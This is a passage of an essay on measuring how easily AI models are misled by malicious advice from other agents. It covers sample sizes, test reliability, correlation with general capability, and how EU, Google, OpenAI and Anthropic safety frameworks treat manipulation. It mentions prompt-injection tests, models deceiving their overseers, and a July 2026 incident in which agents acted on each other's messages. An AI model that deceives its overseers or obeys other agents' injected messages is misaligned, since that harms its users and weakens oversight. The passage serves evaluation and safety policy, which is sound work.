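V is undefined for a model that always succeeds alone, as DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash did in Web Navigation, and unstable for one that nearly always does. It also gives equal weight to missing out on help and being harmed. Evaluators should therefore publish B, M and G alongside any score, and choose the score before seeing the results. They would also need about 480 independent attempts by each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between models A and B with malicious advice (54% against 45%).

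### How many models it takes

Those attempts tell her about two models. To say whether task performance predicts vigilance in general, she needs many models. The number that gives an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r at the usual 5% level is approximately

n = ((1.96 + 0.84)/z_r)² + 3, where z_r = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

A claim that two abilities are nearly unrelated requires more, because the whole 95% interval has to lie close to zero.

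| Aim | Models needed |
|---|---|
| Detect a true correlation of 0.5 | 29 |
| Detect a true correlation of 0.3 | 85 |
| Keep the interval within 0.2 of zero, if the measured correlation is exactly 0 | 97 |
| Have an 80% chance of this, if the true correlation is 0 | About 260 |

The last two rows differ because a measured correlation is rarely exactly zero, even when the true correlation is zero. With only six models, as in October, a true correlation of 0.5 would be statistically significant about one time in six.

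These numbers assume that the scores contain no measurement error. Reliability is the share of the variance in a set of scores that comes from real differences between models rather than from chance. If two tests have reliabilities R_x and R_y, the expected correlation between their scores is

r_observed = r_true × √(R_x × R_y)

If two tests have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, a true correlation of 0.6 between the abilities they measure appears as about 0.33. An evaluator would need about 70 models instead of 20 to detect it.

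Reliabilities this low are easy to get. Suppose a group of models' true baselines average 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If each model makes 72 independent attempts, the most that three runs of 24 tasks could provide, chance adds an error of about 5.4 points and the reliability is 0.46. Raising it to 0.9 would take about 750 attempts per model.

The evaluator can estimate each test's reliability by splitting its tasks in half and checking how well scores on one half predict scores on the other. She can then estimate the true correlation by dividing the measured one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, but this also widens the uncertainty. With 30 models and a measured correlation of 0.33, the 95% confidence interval is −0.03 to 0.62. If the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, dividing both ends by √(0.5 × 0.6) gives an interval of −0.06 to 1.13, which extends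 past the maximum possible correlation of 1.

Noise can also create a correlation where none exists. Suppose all models are equally good and equally susceptible, so that their scores differ only by chance, and by the same amount with and without bad advice. A model that scores high by chance in its baseline runs will seem both more capable and more damaged by bad advice. On average, the correlation between the baseline score and the drop will be about 0.71. To avoid this, the evaluator can use half of the baseline runs to measure task performance and the other half to calculate the drop.

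### Models from the same family

The formula for the number of models also assumes that each model provides independent evidence. Two models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so if one is both capable and gullible, the other may well be too. If every family has m models, and ρ_x and ρ_y are the correlations between members of a family on the two measures, n models provide about as much evidence as

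n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ_xρ_y)

independent ones. Thirty models from six developers, with five models each and both correlations at 0.7, are worth only about ten.

Running more pairs doesn't solve this, because a grid of ten advisors and ten acting models has 100 cells, but a correlation between task performance and vigilance still rests on ten models. The evaluator can check how much the result depends on a single developer by leaving out each family in turn. To get a confidence interval, she can repeatedly resample whole families instead of individual models. She should also check the relation within each family, because a developer's more capable models may be more resistant to deception even when differences in training hide that pattern across developers.

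Few evaluators will have access to 85 models, let alone 85 unrelated ones. With only six, they can still test the weaker claim that good task performance doesn't guarantee vigilance, by counting how often bad advice makes a model fail tasks that it reliably solves alone. They can also train one model in two ways and see whether its vigilance changes while its task performance stays the same, as Chen and colleagues did for injected instructions.

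### Comparing a safety test with general capability

Task performance on the same tasks is only one thing a vigilance score might reflect. It might also reflect general capability, which researchers measure by combining many exams. One way is to convert each result into standard deviations from the average of all the models and add them up:

g_i = w_1 z_i1 + w_2 z_i2 + … + w_k z_ik

Here z_i1 is model i's converted result on the first exam and w_1 is that exam's weight. The analyst can choose the weights that spread the models' totals as widely as possible, provided the squared weights add up to 1. Statisticians call the resulting total, g, the first principal component. The analyst can then calculate the correlation between g and any safety score.

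*Safetywashing* (2024) presents comparisons of this kind across dozens of models and safety benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The title refers to the danger that a developer can make a model more capable and present the resulting rise in its safety score as progress on safety.

A one-sided vigilance score could correlate weakly with capability merely because some weak models ignore all advice and some can't complete an attack. The evaluator should use a two-sided score and report its correlation with both g and the baseline on the same tasks, because a generally strong model may be weak at those tasks.

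*Safetywashing* points out that a low correlation with capability isn't a mark of quality either. A test that returned random numbers would also be unrelated to capability. To show that a test measures something real and separate, the evaluator needs reliable scores that correlate more strongly with other tests of vigilance than with capability. Existing measures may not meet this standard. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with faulty information, robustness on one set of tasks was almost unrelated to robustness on the other. If two tests of the same supposed trait don't agree, a weak correlation between either test and capability is little evidence that the trait is separate.

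### What regulators and developers measure now

Regulators and developers have paid more attention to how well models persuade people than to how easily others mislead models. The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) names four risks that developers of general-purpose AI models must always consider, including harmful manipulation. The code defines this as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It lists the capability to persuade or deceive and the tendency to use that capability harmfully as separate sources of risk.

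The code's lists of risk sources do not include a tendency to believe false advice. The closest entries are unreliable performance, interactions with other AI systems, and vulnerability to having safeguards removed. The lists are not exhaustive, so developers could add susceptibility to deception, but nothing in the lists prompts them to.

Many of the code's recommendations for evaluations would suit a test of vigilance. It suggests large enough samples, measures of statistical power, and repeated runs under different conditions. It also calls for evaluators to have the staff and budget to find refusals that make a model look less capable than it is, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Testing that version would help to show how well a model persuades when it doesn't refuse, though removing refusals can also make a model play worse, as Olson and colleagues'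 altered models show.

One provision works badly for vigilance. It lets a developer skip independent external evaluation if a new model meets three conditions for being treated as similarly safe to an older one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks. This makes sense for persuasion, since a weaker persuader is less dangerous. But a model that is worse at spotting bad advice is more dangerous to its user, so a low score on a vigilance test should count against it. Another condition is that there are no known differences in the model's tendencies that would raise the risk, but a developer that hasn't tested for gullibility won't know of any.

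Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) rests on the same assumption that danger comes with capability. Google treats a model that reaches none of its thresholds as an acceptable risk, because the model should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to severe harm. A model reaches the harmful manipulation threshold, which Google calls exploratory, if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, to the point of causing severe harm. Google classes this as misuse, meaning a person uses the model to manipulate others. None of the thresholds covers a person or another model manipulating Google's own models.

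Google DeepMind (2026) also describes a method for measuring how AI systems manipulate people. Researchers record participants' attitudes, randomly assign them to an AI system with explicit steering, one with non-explicit steering or a comparison without AI, and then measure their attitudes and behaviour. They report both efficacy (how well manipulation works) and propensity (how readily the model attempts it). Most contests between models do not separate skill from willingness in this way. The method does not measure how the model responds when someone tries to manipulate it.

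OpenAI has moved persuasion in and out of its formal risk categories. In April 2025 it published *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, which describes how it tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that many of the problems need solutions at the level of systems or society, and that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm. The blogger Zvi, who quotes this explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found it unconvincing.

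Harmful manipulation does appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules. OpenAI sets three tiers of risk for cyberattacks, for chemical and biological weapons, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The tiers for loss of control include a model's ability to deceive the people overseeing it, but not whether others can deceive the model, although the agents in the July 2026 incident acted partly on each other's messages.

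Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no heading on persuasion or susceptibility to deception, though either its Frontier Safety Roadmap or its Risk Reports, which have external review, could cover both. Anthropic also says that it meets legal requirements for safety frameworks through other public documents, such as its Frontier Compliance Framework. The EU code requires developers to consider harmful manipulation, so one would expect Anthropic to address persuasion in those documents.

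Prompt injection tests come closest to filling the gap. But readers can't tell from an attack success rate in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, whether the model believes false claims or still uses good advice. Adding messages with good advice to the same test and publishing both results would take little extra work, and would let readers identify a model that disregards everything it reads.

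The choice between models A and B depends on what proportion of the advice a model receives in use is malicious, which no test before release can establish. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the European Commission's AI Office discussed with the code's signatories how information on real-world use could complement evaluations before release. Evaluators could measure this proportion from records of the messages that deployed agents receive, provided that someone checks which messages were honest.
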